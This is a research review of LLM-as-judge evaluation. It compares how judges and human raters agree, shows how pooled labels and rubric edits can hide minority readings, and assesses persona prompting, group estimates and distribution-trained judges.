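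Raters and judges scored each answer on three rubrics. Linguistic acceptability is whether the answer sounds grammatical and natural to a native speaker, hallucination is whether it contains unsupported content, and task quality is whether it meets the task's constraints, which a rater can verify. All the correlations below are between pairs of individual raters or judges.

| Rubric | Judge–judge | Judge–human | Human–human | Judge–human if all shared one standard |
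|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.50 |

The last column shows whether random error could explain the low judge–human correlations. If judges and humans all followed one standard and made independent errors, the judge–human correlation would be about the square root of the product of the judge–judge and human–human correlations. The observed correlation is lower than this by 42% on linguistic acceptability, 33% on hallucinations and 17% on task quality.

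On the first two rubrics, the judges have something in common that the humans don't share. Adopting the majority reading would not produce this result, because under the same assumptions, judges that followed a reading held by two thirds of the raters would fall short by at most about a seventh.

The judges may agree with one another without sharing a considered view of good Bengali or Hindi. They may all be poor at judging what sounds natural, or they may detect the same qualities as the raters but weight them differently. Mukherjee and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. The gap between judge–judge and judge–human agreement varied widely by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

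The relative gap is even larger on the other benchmark, which covers community health advice. When 14 judges chose the better of two answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with one another but 0.128 with humans. However, the released data merge all the human ratings without identifying the raters, so there is no figure for agreement between humans to compare with these. Disagreement among the humans about which answer was better could partly explain the judges' low agreement with them.

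### Averaging the judges

Mukherjee and colleagues also express the correlations as angles. They treat a rater's scores on all the answers as one long list of numbers, subtract the rater's average, and regard the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The angle θ between two such arrows satisfies

cos θ = |r|

where r is the ordinary correlation. Perfect correlation gives 0°, and no correlation gives 90°. For a single rubric the angle contains no information beyond the correlation, but it helps to picture what happens when a benchmark averages its judges. Individual errors point in different directions and cancel, while anything the judges share remains.

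The table gives angles to the average of two human raters. The first three columns of angles come from the study, and the last is an estimate from the averaging formula.

| Rubric | One judge | Average of five judges | One held-out human | Average of five humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 64.4° | about 52° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° | about 51° |
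| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 56.4° | about 43° |

The average of five LLM judges does better than one human on task quality, but not on the other rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that no number of similar judges would match even one human on linguistic acceptability or hallucinations. That claim is fragile because it assumes that the gains from extra judges shrink faster than they usually do in averaging. Fitting the averaging formula to their figures gives limits near 64° and 62° as more judges are added, which is about level with one human or slightly better.

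The broader point holds up better when the groups are the same size. On these two rubrics, the average of five judges is still about 15° further from the human reference than the average of five humans would be. Adding judges brings their average closer to the standard they share, which differs from the one people would converge on.

Combining judges with weights does not recover the missing information either. Mukherjee and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted the average human score, but these left about 80% of the variation in that score unexplained on linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, and 55% on task quality. Differences between individual raters would account for roughly 37 and 27 percentage points of this. Those differences may reflect minority readings as well as carelessness.

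### Narrow score ranges

The judges also used less of the scale than people did. The standard deviation of their scores was 69–78% of a typical human rater's. On the health benchmark, the figure averaged 44% for the 14 untrained judges.

A narrow range of scores doesn't explain the low correlations, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. When Mukherjee and colleagues stretched each judge's scores to match the human distribution, the angles on the three-rater benchmark changed by at most 0.13°. Fine-tuning on human labels raised the spread on the health benchmark from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it, but the angle to human scores stayed at 87–88°.

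However, a narrow range is a problem for coverage, as with the middling scores the judges gave the Thai answer without the decisive section.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*. They had language models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks in interviews with mathematics teachers, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge them. The judge gave 59 of 60 interpretations the top score for coherence, so the score was almost useless for telling them apart.

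On faithfulness, the same judge used the full scale but seemed to reward different qualities than the trained human raters did. It gave 2 out of 5 to an interpretation of an exclamation as astonishment because the speaker had not explicitly expressed astonishment, while the humans' average rating was 4.89. In other cases it gave full marks to sentences that repeated the topic but explained little. Some of the difference comes from the rubrics, because the judge scored whether each response was grounded in the text, whereas the humans scored accuracy, nuance and coherence.

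### Grouping items by human consensus

Like an overall alpha, an overall correlation does not show which items divide people. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed grouping items by how much human raters disagree and reporting the judge's results for each group. They found that on disputed items an automatic judge can agree with the majority label more closely than people agree with each other.

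He, Shan and colleagues test how much of this apparent lead is real in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They used three software-engineering datasets:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, each with three human ratings
- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to code, each with six
- 124 code snippets rated for readability, each with nine

Six people rated how well each commit message explained the reason for the change. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.69 overall, but on half of the messages the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Their alpha on those messages was only 0.40, whereas GPT-4's alpha with the median human score was 0.63.

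Most of GPT-4's lead came from being compared with an easier target. Human alpha rose to 0.57 when He and colleagues compared each human with the median of the other five, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. In a further check, three raters decided which messages were contested and the other three supplied the human scores. This reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.03.

The code summaries needed a different check because each had only three ratings, so holding one out left two for comparison. On summaries where all three people gave different content scores, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43 for both Java and Python code (a gap of −0.43, human minus judge). He et al. then put a human in the judge's place by holding out one rating. They called a summary contested if the other two ratings differed, and measured the held-out human's lead in the same way.

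| Who takes the judge's place | Java gap | Python gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, original comparison | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| A held-out human, control | −0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, same summaries and raters as the control | −0.26 | −0.30 |

An ordinary human rater put in the judge's place gets a lead as large as GPT-4-turbo's original one. The researchers selected the contested summaries because the two remaining raters disagreed on them, so those raters' agreement is bound to look poor, while the rater in the judge's place had no part in the selection. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller than the human's.

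The newer judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all agreed less with the pooled scores than held-out humans did on nearly every rubric, and none consistently beat the older judges. On the reasons given in commit messages, their alphas were 0.60 to 0.64, against 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for a held-out human. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because the original researchers chose that model and prompt because they did best on these data.

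Results on unanimous items are more informative about the judges' standard. On code summaries to which all three people gave the same content score, the three newer judges had alphas of only 0.52 to 0.68 with that score. The judges can't have been siding with a minority of the raters on these summaries, because there was none. The differences could be random errors, or the judge could be applying a standard of its own. The judge could also share a minority view that none of the raters held, since a reading held by 20% of people would be absent from a random group of three about half the time.

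He and colleagues compare each judge with people but not with the other judges, so their results don't show whether the newer models depart from the unanimous score in the same direction.

They also propose a summary score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which 0 means random scoring and 1 means agreement as close as that between humans. It gives more weight to items on which people agree. In their example on a five-point scale, three ratings of 5 get a weight of 2, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get 0. This weighting is sensible for ranking judges by accuracy, but it means a judge could leave out every minority reading on the most divisive items without lowering its score.

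### Rubric judges that err in the same places

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report enough data to compare all three figures on six kinds of text. Their judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The table gives average weighted kappas, which penalise large differences more than small ones. The last column compares each human rater with the rounded average of the others, so it is close to a matched baseline.

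| Material | Judge–judge | Judge–pooled human label | Held-out human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Dialogue replies based on a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Dialogue replies based on facts | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

In the last four rows, the judges agree closely with one another and are closer to the pooled label than a single person is, as expected if they lean towards the majority reading. The judges have a small advantage because their target averages one more rating than the held-out human's.

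The learner essays look more like the Indic results, but the LLM judges' harsher scoring explains much of the difference. Human raters put 36.3% of the scores in the top two levels, while no LLM judge put more than 4.2% there. The judges also used rubrics written by Rao and Callison-Burch, not the raters' original instructions, so the raters may have followed conventions that the judges never saw. Testing this would require changing the rubric.

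The judges often made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on 84 answers on which Jev was most confident and wrong. The LLM judges repeated Jev's answer 96.0% of the time, versus the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Stronger models from the same companies repeated it almost as often (94.8%).

The study counts a judge's grade as wrong when it differs from the pooled label. Of the 72 confident errors with several human ratings, 62 were on items on which the raters disagreed. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore match a grade that one of the raters gave. The study does not report how often this happened, so its results can't show whether the judges all adopted a minority reading or all made the same mistake.

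### Whether judges register human disagreement

LLM judges that give the same grade might still be less certain about contested items. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges a way to express that uncertainty. Three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered fourteen questions about the legal philosophy behind each, such as whether it leaned towards natural law or legal positivism. They could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.474.

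Ten language models answered the same questions. All of them chose "Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three annotators differed. The models also agreed least with people on the questions where people agreed least with each other. So the models' answers contain some information about where experts disagree.

The models may have answered "Hard to Say" without recognising two defensible readings. With three options, the annotators can all differ only if one of them chose "Hard to Say", so the models may partly have been agreeing with that person. Some opinions may also contain too few clues about the author's philosophy to support either reading, which could make both people and models hesitate. If one expert sees natural law and another sees positivism, a judge that answers "Hard to Say" gives neither expert's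 answer.

For most of the models, the most common disagreement with an annotator was of this hesitant kind. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 more often chose the opposite side.

Benchmarks scored from 1 to 5 have no "Hard to Say" option, but researchers can look at the probability a model assigns to each score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the spread of these probabilities with the spread of human scores. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot responses, the two spreads were weakly related for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and unrelated for complexity and verbosity.

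*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that judges' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy. Some methods send an item to a human only when the judge's confidence is low, which assumes that confidence falls as the risk of human disagreement rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* warns that this assumption may fail in practice, and trains a separate model to estimate confidence instead. Such a model could flag the slow-cooker stew for human review, but the flag would not show whether any judge had counted working time.

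### Which explanations these comparisons can separate

Comparing all three agreement figures can show whether the judges follow the majority human reading or a standard of their own, provided that judges and humans are asked to judge the same thing. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the judges cover the range of legitimate human readings, as the lottery example shows.

Comparing a judge only with a pooled label can favor judges that leave out minority readings, as with the median scores in the Thai study. Calderon, Reichart and Dror prove a version of this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Their test measures whether a judge does at least as well as each human annotator at matching the other annotators. When matching means giving the same label, the best possible judge always predicts the majority vote and earns a perfect score.

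Grouping items by how much human raters agree helps interpret a judge's departures from the consensus label. On unanimous items, a departure is more likely to be an error or reflect a different standard, while on contested items it may match what some of the raters thought. Determining which explanation applies requires tracking each judge's and rater's labels across items.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, describe a further obstacle, which is that a rater may have to choose one score despite considering several reasonable. If two cooks grade the same stew differently, each might accept the other's grade or think it plainly wrong, and their single scores wouldn't show which.

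Some datasets also omit the information needed to track one person's reading across items. The code-summary data list three scores for each summary but don't identify who gave them, so nobody can check whether the low scores came from one person applying a stricter rule or from occasional lapses by different people.

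## Experiments that change the rubric or the judge's perspective

In the comparisons so far, the judges mostly worked from fixed instructions. Changing the instructions can show what their agreement depends on, and whether judges that leave out a minority reading can apply it.

### Rewriting the clauses on which judges disagree

Developers often suspect the rubric when judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a way to repair a rubric using only the judges' outputs. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into clauses. Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) then marked practice answers as passing or failing each clause. The editor rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most, up to five per rubric and never more than half of the rubric's clauses. It worked from the disputed answers and the judges' reasons,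 without human scores.

Because almost any edit might help judges agree, for instance by adding examples, the same editor also rewrote an equal number of the other clauses as a control. The judges then used each version of the rubric to grade new answers from SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR (chat replies that draw on given facts). Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

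| Dataset | Alpha, compared with original rubric | Alpha, compared with control edits | Agreement with humans, compared with original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646 (interval for the gain 0.046 to 0.092), while agreement with the experts' average score did not detectably change (interval for the change −0.037 to 0.021). The other two datasets did not meet the criterion. On HealthBench, the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of the graded answers, which may be why alpha hardly changed.

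In the recipe example, making the one working-time judge agree with the other two raised alpha to 1.00. An editor could do this by adding "from start to finish" to the rubric, but "hands-on work" would raise alpha just as much, and the judges' outputs don't show which wording the cooks would accept. If the editor adds "from start to finish", the panel's majority vote on every recipe stays the same, so its agreement with the majority of cooks doesn't change either, even though the panel has lost the working-time reading.

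The SummEval result is consistent with that explanation, but also with a harmless one, that the edits removed random errors that averaging five judges had already cancelled. The study can't distinguish the two because it used the raters' mean score as the human target on SummEval and USR, and the physicians' majority verdict on HealthBench. The HealthBench comparison also left out answers on which the physicians tied, which are the most likely to be contested.

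Some disagreements over a clause result from plain errors. Under one HealthBench clause, a response passes only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. In a trial before the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response broke this rule but then recorded a pass. Rewording such a clause does not reduce coverage of legitimate readings.

Agreement with humans was slightly higher for the control edits than for the targeted ones on all three datasets, by 0.007 to 0.022, but each interval includes zero, so the difference could be chance. Han and Kim suggest using judges' disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what the clauses should mean. That is sensible for a benchmark intended to have a single reading, though the designers still have to choose between meanings if the human labels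 conflict.

### Agreement that comes from a shared rubric

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) instead removed the shared rubric in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. In the main experiment, three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored 32 models on 100 writing tasks at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. This produced 105,600 evaluations. The judges' average scores ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72.

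For two of the 32 models, Song and colleagues varied how much of the rubric the judges shared. The table gives the average correlation between judges.

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1's answers | Qwen3-235B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since each judge wrote its own rubric | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The names of five qualities | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A full rubric written by Claude | 0.61 | 0.65 |

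The five names were content, style, structure, language and creativity, and each judge still wrote its own criteria for them. Sharing the names raised the average correlation from about 0.24 to 0.62. Sharing a full rubric added little, although that result covers only Gemini and GPT. Song and colleagues conclude that the rubric's structure accounts for about 62% of the judges' agreement, which is roughly the rise in correlation divided by the final correlation.

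They also call much of this agreement an illusion, which doesn't follow. If one cook scores recipes on time and another on washing-up, their scores will differ, and a rubric is meant to make them score the same thing. But the result does show that a panel's agreement depends heavily on choices the designers made before any judge read an answer. The Thai study supports this, since alpha fell when the researchers withheld the grading regulation or the reference answer.

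### Surface features and expert knowledge

Song and colleagues also argue that judges agree because they reward the same surface features, such as tidy formatting and a confident tone. In one task, a model had to write a pitch to investors in a Chinese education company. It proposed rapid growth in paid after-school tutoring, which China had banned in 2021. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its professional style.

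The researchers then had each judge write down what an expert would know about the task, list the biases it might show, and build a rubric from these notes before scoring. Claude lowered its score for the pitch to 6.5, citing the ban and contradictions in the financial figures. GPT gave it 3.7, and Gemini stayed at 9.9.

Claude and GPT found faults in the pitch that Gemini seems to have missed or excused, so their new disagreement is not between two legitimate readings. Before the change, all the judges had probably made the same mistake, so their agreement did not reveal it. Expert knowledge can therefore lower alpha while improving the grades.

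Across all tasks, the procedure lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 on DeepSeek-R1's answers and from 0.67 to 0.53 on Qwen3-235B's. This is weak evidence about surface features, because the researchers did not vary an answer's formatting or tone while keeping its substance fixed. The procedure also gave each judge its own rubric, which the researchers say is enough to reduce agreement sharply. They had no human scores, so they could not check whether the new grades were closer to expert opinion.

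The effect seemed to depend on the subject. Agreement rose by 0.27 for academic writing and 0.22 for education, and fell by 0.06 for literature. Song and colleagues suggest that knowledge makes judges agree more where a field has settled standards and less where taste matters. That is plausible, and it would mean that experts' knowledge brings out more than one reading in literature. But a fall of 0.06 in literature is hard to reconcile with the much larger overall fall. The paper also gives two sets of figures for what appears to be the same procedure, 0.43 and 0.53 in one place and 0.22 and 0.25 in another.

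### Shared observations and different priorities

The two cooks would agree on every fact about the stew and disagree only about which facts matter in deciding whether it is "quick". *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in how people and models choose between chatbot responses.

Cao and colleagues asked seven people to choose the better response in each of 23 pairs, and then to say which response had more of certain qualities, such as humour or explanatory depth. In comparisons between two raters, they agreed about the qualities in 1,003 of 1,087 cases (92%) but about the better response in only 246 of 396 (62%). People can therefore see the same qualities in two responses and still prefer different ones. The researchers picked 21 of the 23 pairs because LLM judges had disagreed about them, so these percentages don't show how common this pattern is.

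LLM judges did this as well. On a pair of home workout plans, 8 judges preferred plan A and 11 preferred plan B. All 19 found B more specific, but all 18 that answered consistently found A more insightful.

Cao and colleagues describe a judge's priorities with a weight for each quality. In a version with only two qualities, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂))

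where d₁ is +1 if A is more insightful and −1 if B is, d₂ does the same for specificity, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. For the workout plans, d₁ is +1 and d₂ is −1. A judge that gives insight a weight of 2 and specificity a weight of 1 prefers A with a probability of 73%. If the weights are the other way round, the probability is 27%.

Cao and colleagues fitted the real model, which had 87 qualities, to each judge's choices on 50,013 pairs. Weights fitted to separate halves of a judge's choices matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, while the weights of different judges correlated at 0.61 on average. Each judge therefore had fairly stable priorities of its own. Such priorities come close to being a reading, since they are a consistent way of deciding what "better" means, but they are not always a legitimate one. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness,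 which a rubric that puts correctness first would rule out.

The judges agreed less about the qualities than the main results suggest. Cao and colleagues asked about each quality twice, swapping the order of the responses, and kept only the comparisons where the judge gave the same answer both times. With that filter, judges agreed on qualities 91% of the time and on the better response 77% of the time. With only one answer per question, the figures were nearly equal, at 76.5% and 76.7%. Even with the filter, judges disagreed about some important qualities. For example, when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. In those cases the judges may disagree about the facts as well as about priorities.

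### Adapting a judge to other priorities

If a judge already notices the relevant qualities, changing the weights on them might be enough to make it follow another standard. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons of the qualities and fitted new weights to the preferences recorded in each of 17 source datasets. Average agreement with those preferences on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain was 4.0 percentage points when one dataset with very marked differences in style was excluded.

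The researchers tested four of the judges to see how many labels this takes. Two improved with 32 labelled pairs per dataset, and all four improved with 128. Fine-tuning the models on 256 labelled pairs worked less well than fitting new weights to the same number of pairs.

Telling the judges which qualities mattered was less reliable. Cao and colleagues put the six most influential qualities for each dataset into a rubric, and agreement rose by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points. But for Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of the four judges, the rubric also moved the weights slightly further from the target. A rubric that includes insight and specificity still doesn't specify which should take priority when they conflict.

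The new weights were fitted to the preference labels of whole datasets. Some of those labels came from benchmark designers or other AI models, and none represented a minority of raters separately. Someone could use the method to fit weights to one dissenting expert, but that expert would have to label perhaps a hundred or more answers. Thai examiner A graded only five of the answers to the disputed question.

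### Asking a judge to answer as someone else

Persona prompting needs no labels. The prompt describes a person, for example by age, sex and background, and asks the model to respond as that person would. One might expect a panel of varied personas to produce varied readings.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) compared a panel of LLM personas with the human annotators it was meant to imitate. The study used Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, to label tweets about Brexit for hate speech and conversations with chatbots for abuse. Each persona followed the published description of the annotators.

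| Data | Human alpha | Alpha among individual personas |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit tweets | 0.35 | 0.58 to 0.81 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.91 |

The higher figure in each range comes from the least random temperature setting. The personas agreed more than the humans did at every setting except the most random one, and that exception could be noise.

Only two of the eight personas for the chatbot conversations gave labels that resembled those of any human annotator. The labels from one of these, a white British woman, resembled those of seven of the eight annotators. Half the annotators of the Brexit tweets were Muslims or immigrants, and half were researchers with a Western background. The labels from the persona of a male Muslim migrant resembled those of two annotators in the Western group. A panel of these personas would have missed most of the differences between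 the human annotators, even though the personas had diverse backgrounds.

Newer models can fail in a similar way. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, estimated how offensive different age groups find Reddit comments on average. They gave GPT-5.2 personas and repeated the estimate 20 times, each time with a confidence interval. The interval contained the group's actual average in 25% of trials for people aged 18 to 34, in 15% for people aged 50 and over, and in none for people aged 35 to 49. The results were much better for how polite the groups find emails, at 100%, 85% and 95%. Across eight models, persona prompting was the least predictable of the prompting methods and often the worst.

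### Estimating what a group thinks

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For each of 120 comments, at least 50 members of the target group had said whether they themselves found it toxic, so the researchers knew the approximate answer. The GPT models they tested came closer to it than a single human estimator did, even one who belonged to the group.

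For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts. That is a lower bar than it sounds. If a share p of the group finds a comment toxic, the expected squared error from polling n members is

p(1 − p)/n

When p is 60%, polling four women gives an expected squared error of 0.06. A model's estimate that is off by 24 percentage points has a squared error of 0.058, which is slightly lower. A model can therefore estimate a group's opinion more accurately than a poll of a few members and still be far off, because such small polls are unreliable.

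Amin and colleagues expect models to have the advantage when the group is large and varied, when there is money for only a few human labels, or when the available people are outsiders. In a second dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, one model's errors grew as the groups became more specific and were generally larger for less common groups. People were also better than most of the models at recognising which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. A minority reading held by a few specialists seems closer to these harder cases.

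Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made it worse at estimating how many people would object to a comment. Amin and colleagues read the reasoning and found that models tended to switch from making this estimate to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. Ni and colleagues similarly saw a reasoning model assume that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way.

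The poor results for personas on offensiveness and the good results for group estimates are compatible because the prompts and tests differed. A persona prompt asks for one person's rating, while Amin and colleagues asked for a percentage. Ni and colleagues found that models predict disagreement better when asked for shares directly. Mehrotra and colleagues averaged over many comments, which cancels random errors but not consistent bias. Amin and colleagues compared a model's errors on each comment with the errors of one person or a few people, who are often far off themselves.

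Even a perfect estimate of a group's opinion may not identify a reading, because a group can average 3 out of 5 when everyone chooses 3 or when half choose 1 and half choose 5. Readings also don't follow demographic lines neatly. In the data that Mehrotra and colleagues used, raters in their twenties gave a comment dismissing women's studies the highest offensiveness score, and most raters over 50 gave it the lowest, but one rater in the 50–54 age group also gave it the highest. Bar examiners who disagree about a missing citation may be of the same age and sex and have the same training.

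### Correcting model labels with a small human sample

Mehrotra and colleagues do not rely on the model to represent each group. They collect ratings from a small sample of people and use them to correct the model's average. In its simplest form, the calculation is

corrected average = model's average over all texts + average of (human rating − model rating) over the sample

If a model's average offensiveness rating is 2.3, and people in a group rate the sampled comments 0.5 lower than the model did, the corrected average for that group is 1.8. Using the model's ratings reduces the random error in the estimate, and correcting them with the group's ratings removes the bias.

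With 200 human ratings, the confidence intervals for offensiveness contained the actual average in 95% of trials for all three age groups. For people aged 50 and over, the error fell from 28.4 percentage points with personas to 5.2. Most of the benefit came from having any human sample. The researchers' main innovation was to collect more of the 200 ratings from groups that the model was likely to get wrong. Compared with random sampling, this reduced the error for the over-50s only slightly (from 5.6 to 5.2) and increased the average error across the age groups (from 3.9 to 6.0).

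Mehrotra and colleagues use "coverage" in the usual statistical sense, to mean the share of trials in which the interval contains the group's average. This does not measure whether a panel's scores include each legitimate reading. A method could have 95% coverage for the average score of all bar examiners without showing that one of them would fail an essay that the others pass.

### Judges that give a distribution

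An ordinary judge returns one grade, but it also assigns a probability to every other grade. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained judges to make these probabilities match the shares of people who chose each grade. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose grade i and qᵢ is the judge's probability for it. If people split 70–30 and the judge's probabilities are 99% and 1%, the divergence is about 0.78. With 80% and 20% it is 0.03, and with a perfect match it is zero.

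The table gives the divergence for one of their judges, Qwen2.5-7B. MT-Bench contains people's preferences between chatbot answers.

| Dataset | No training | Trained on the commonest human label | Trained on the human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| SummEval | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Training on the shares of human labels brought the judge's probabilities closer to human opinion on every dataset, but hardly changed its top label. On SNLI, the top label matched the most common human label 93.0% of the time after this training and 92.6% after training on the most common label alone. On MNLI, the figures were 89.0% and 89.2%. A benchmark that records only each judge's top label would therefore gain almost nothing from the better probabilities.

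The human shares were rough estimates because SNLI and MNLI had five annotators per item and some MT-Bench pairs had only one. The judge's written explanation also supports only one of the possible grades, so a reader learns that 30% of people might disagree but not why.

More recent work shows that simple corrections can achieve much of the improvement. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) tested several methods on 14 sets of human judgments, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to about 0.83 for no overlap. The untrained judge averaged 0.565. Chen and colleagues' training method reduced this to 0.338, and the paper's own method, which adjusts the model's internal activations but not its weights, reduced it to 0.352. A formula that only rescaled the judge's output probabilities reduced it to 0.377.

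Such a formula does not take the answer being graded as an input. It can correct general habits, like excessive confidence or a preference for certain grades, but it can identify contested answers only from the judge's probabilities. Much of the gain may therefore come from lowering confidence on all answers. Fine-tuning on the Indian-language health data likewise widened the range of the judges' scores without bringing those scores closer to the human ones. Lyu and colleagues also needed human ratings for each quality they wanted to predict, and in early tests, their method carried over poorly from the benchmark it was trained on to others.

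Even if a judge perfectly matched the share of people who gave each answer, its output would not show whether the same people hold the minority view from one item to the next. The ChaosNLI labels have the same limitation.

### Elicited and unprompted coverage

Coverage is elicited if a judge applies a minority reading after someone states the rule behind it, describes the people who hold it or trains the judge on their labels. Coverage is unprompted if at least one judge in an ordinary panel consistently applies that reading when given only the benchmark's rubric. Experiments with refitted weights, personas, group estimates and trained distributions all provide evidence about elicited coverage. Published benchmark scores usually come from ordinary panels, where no one has supplied the minority reading.

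Judges can be quite good at following a rule they would not have chosen. GPT-4 moved closer to human annotators when Verga and colleagues told it to ignore an answer's wider accuracy. If told that omitting the decisive section is fatal, most of the Thai judges would probably give answer C1 a very low mark. Their original scores of 5.5 and 6 would still not reflect the view that the omission is fatal.

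It is safer to draw conclusions from a judge's failure. A judge that cannot apply a clearly stated rule when told to is unlikely to apply it consistently on its own. A failed persona prompt is weaker evidence because it only describes a kind of person, so the model has to infer the rule. The persona of a Muslim migrant may have failed because Llama 2 could not apply that annotator's standard, or because a short description did not convey it.

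Designers can use elicited readings by grading everything once under each reading. The recipe website could run its three judges once with "quick means start to finish" in the rubric and once with "quick means little hands-on work". All three judges would fail the stew in the first run and pass it in the second. Alpha could be 1.00 in both runs, and the two sets of scores together would cover both readings. Swapping judges can also bring a panel closer to the spread of human labels, but it does not specify which reading each judge should apply.

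Grading twice requires someone to know both readings in advance and write them down clearly. In the Thai study, the regulation did not mention the dispute over missing sections. The dispute came to light only because three examiners had graded the same answers.

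## How to test whether a minority reading is covered

A benchmark's designers can look for disputes like the one over missing sections before they choose judges. They need qualified people to grade a sample of answers and explain their grades. Once the designers have written down what each reading implies, they can check whether any judge on the panel applies that reading.

### Finding what the rubric leaves open

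The search starts with the rubric's wording. Some terms, such as "good" in the Thai regulation, name a quality without specifying how much of it is enough. Others name a quality that people understand differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a rubric OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. It uses terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions define differently. For each such term, the designers can try to write an answer that two defensible interpretations would score differently.

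They also need real answers, because nobody can foresee every dispute. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) recommends having several models grade a large set and sending people the items on which the models disagree. This finds unclear instructions with little human effort, but it can miss the items that matter most for coverage. If every judge applies the majority reading, the judges agree and nobody looks at the item. The three main Thai judges gave answer C1 scores within half a point of one another, while the examiners' scores ranged from 1 to 8. People should therefore also grade a random sample that includes answers on which the judges agree.

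### Letting raters accept more than one score

Each rater should work alone and give a reason for every score. Asking which other scores the rater would accept also helps. Guerdan and colleagues call an item indeterminate if a rater could reasonably give it more than one score, because the item lacks context or the rubric doesn't fully define the quality being scored.

If 70 of 100 cooks fail the slow-cooker stew and 30 pass it, all 100 may still find both grades reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that we cannot tell whether they do from one grade per rater, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several grades seem reasonable. A "maybe" option reserved for such cases would be enough.

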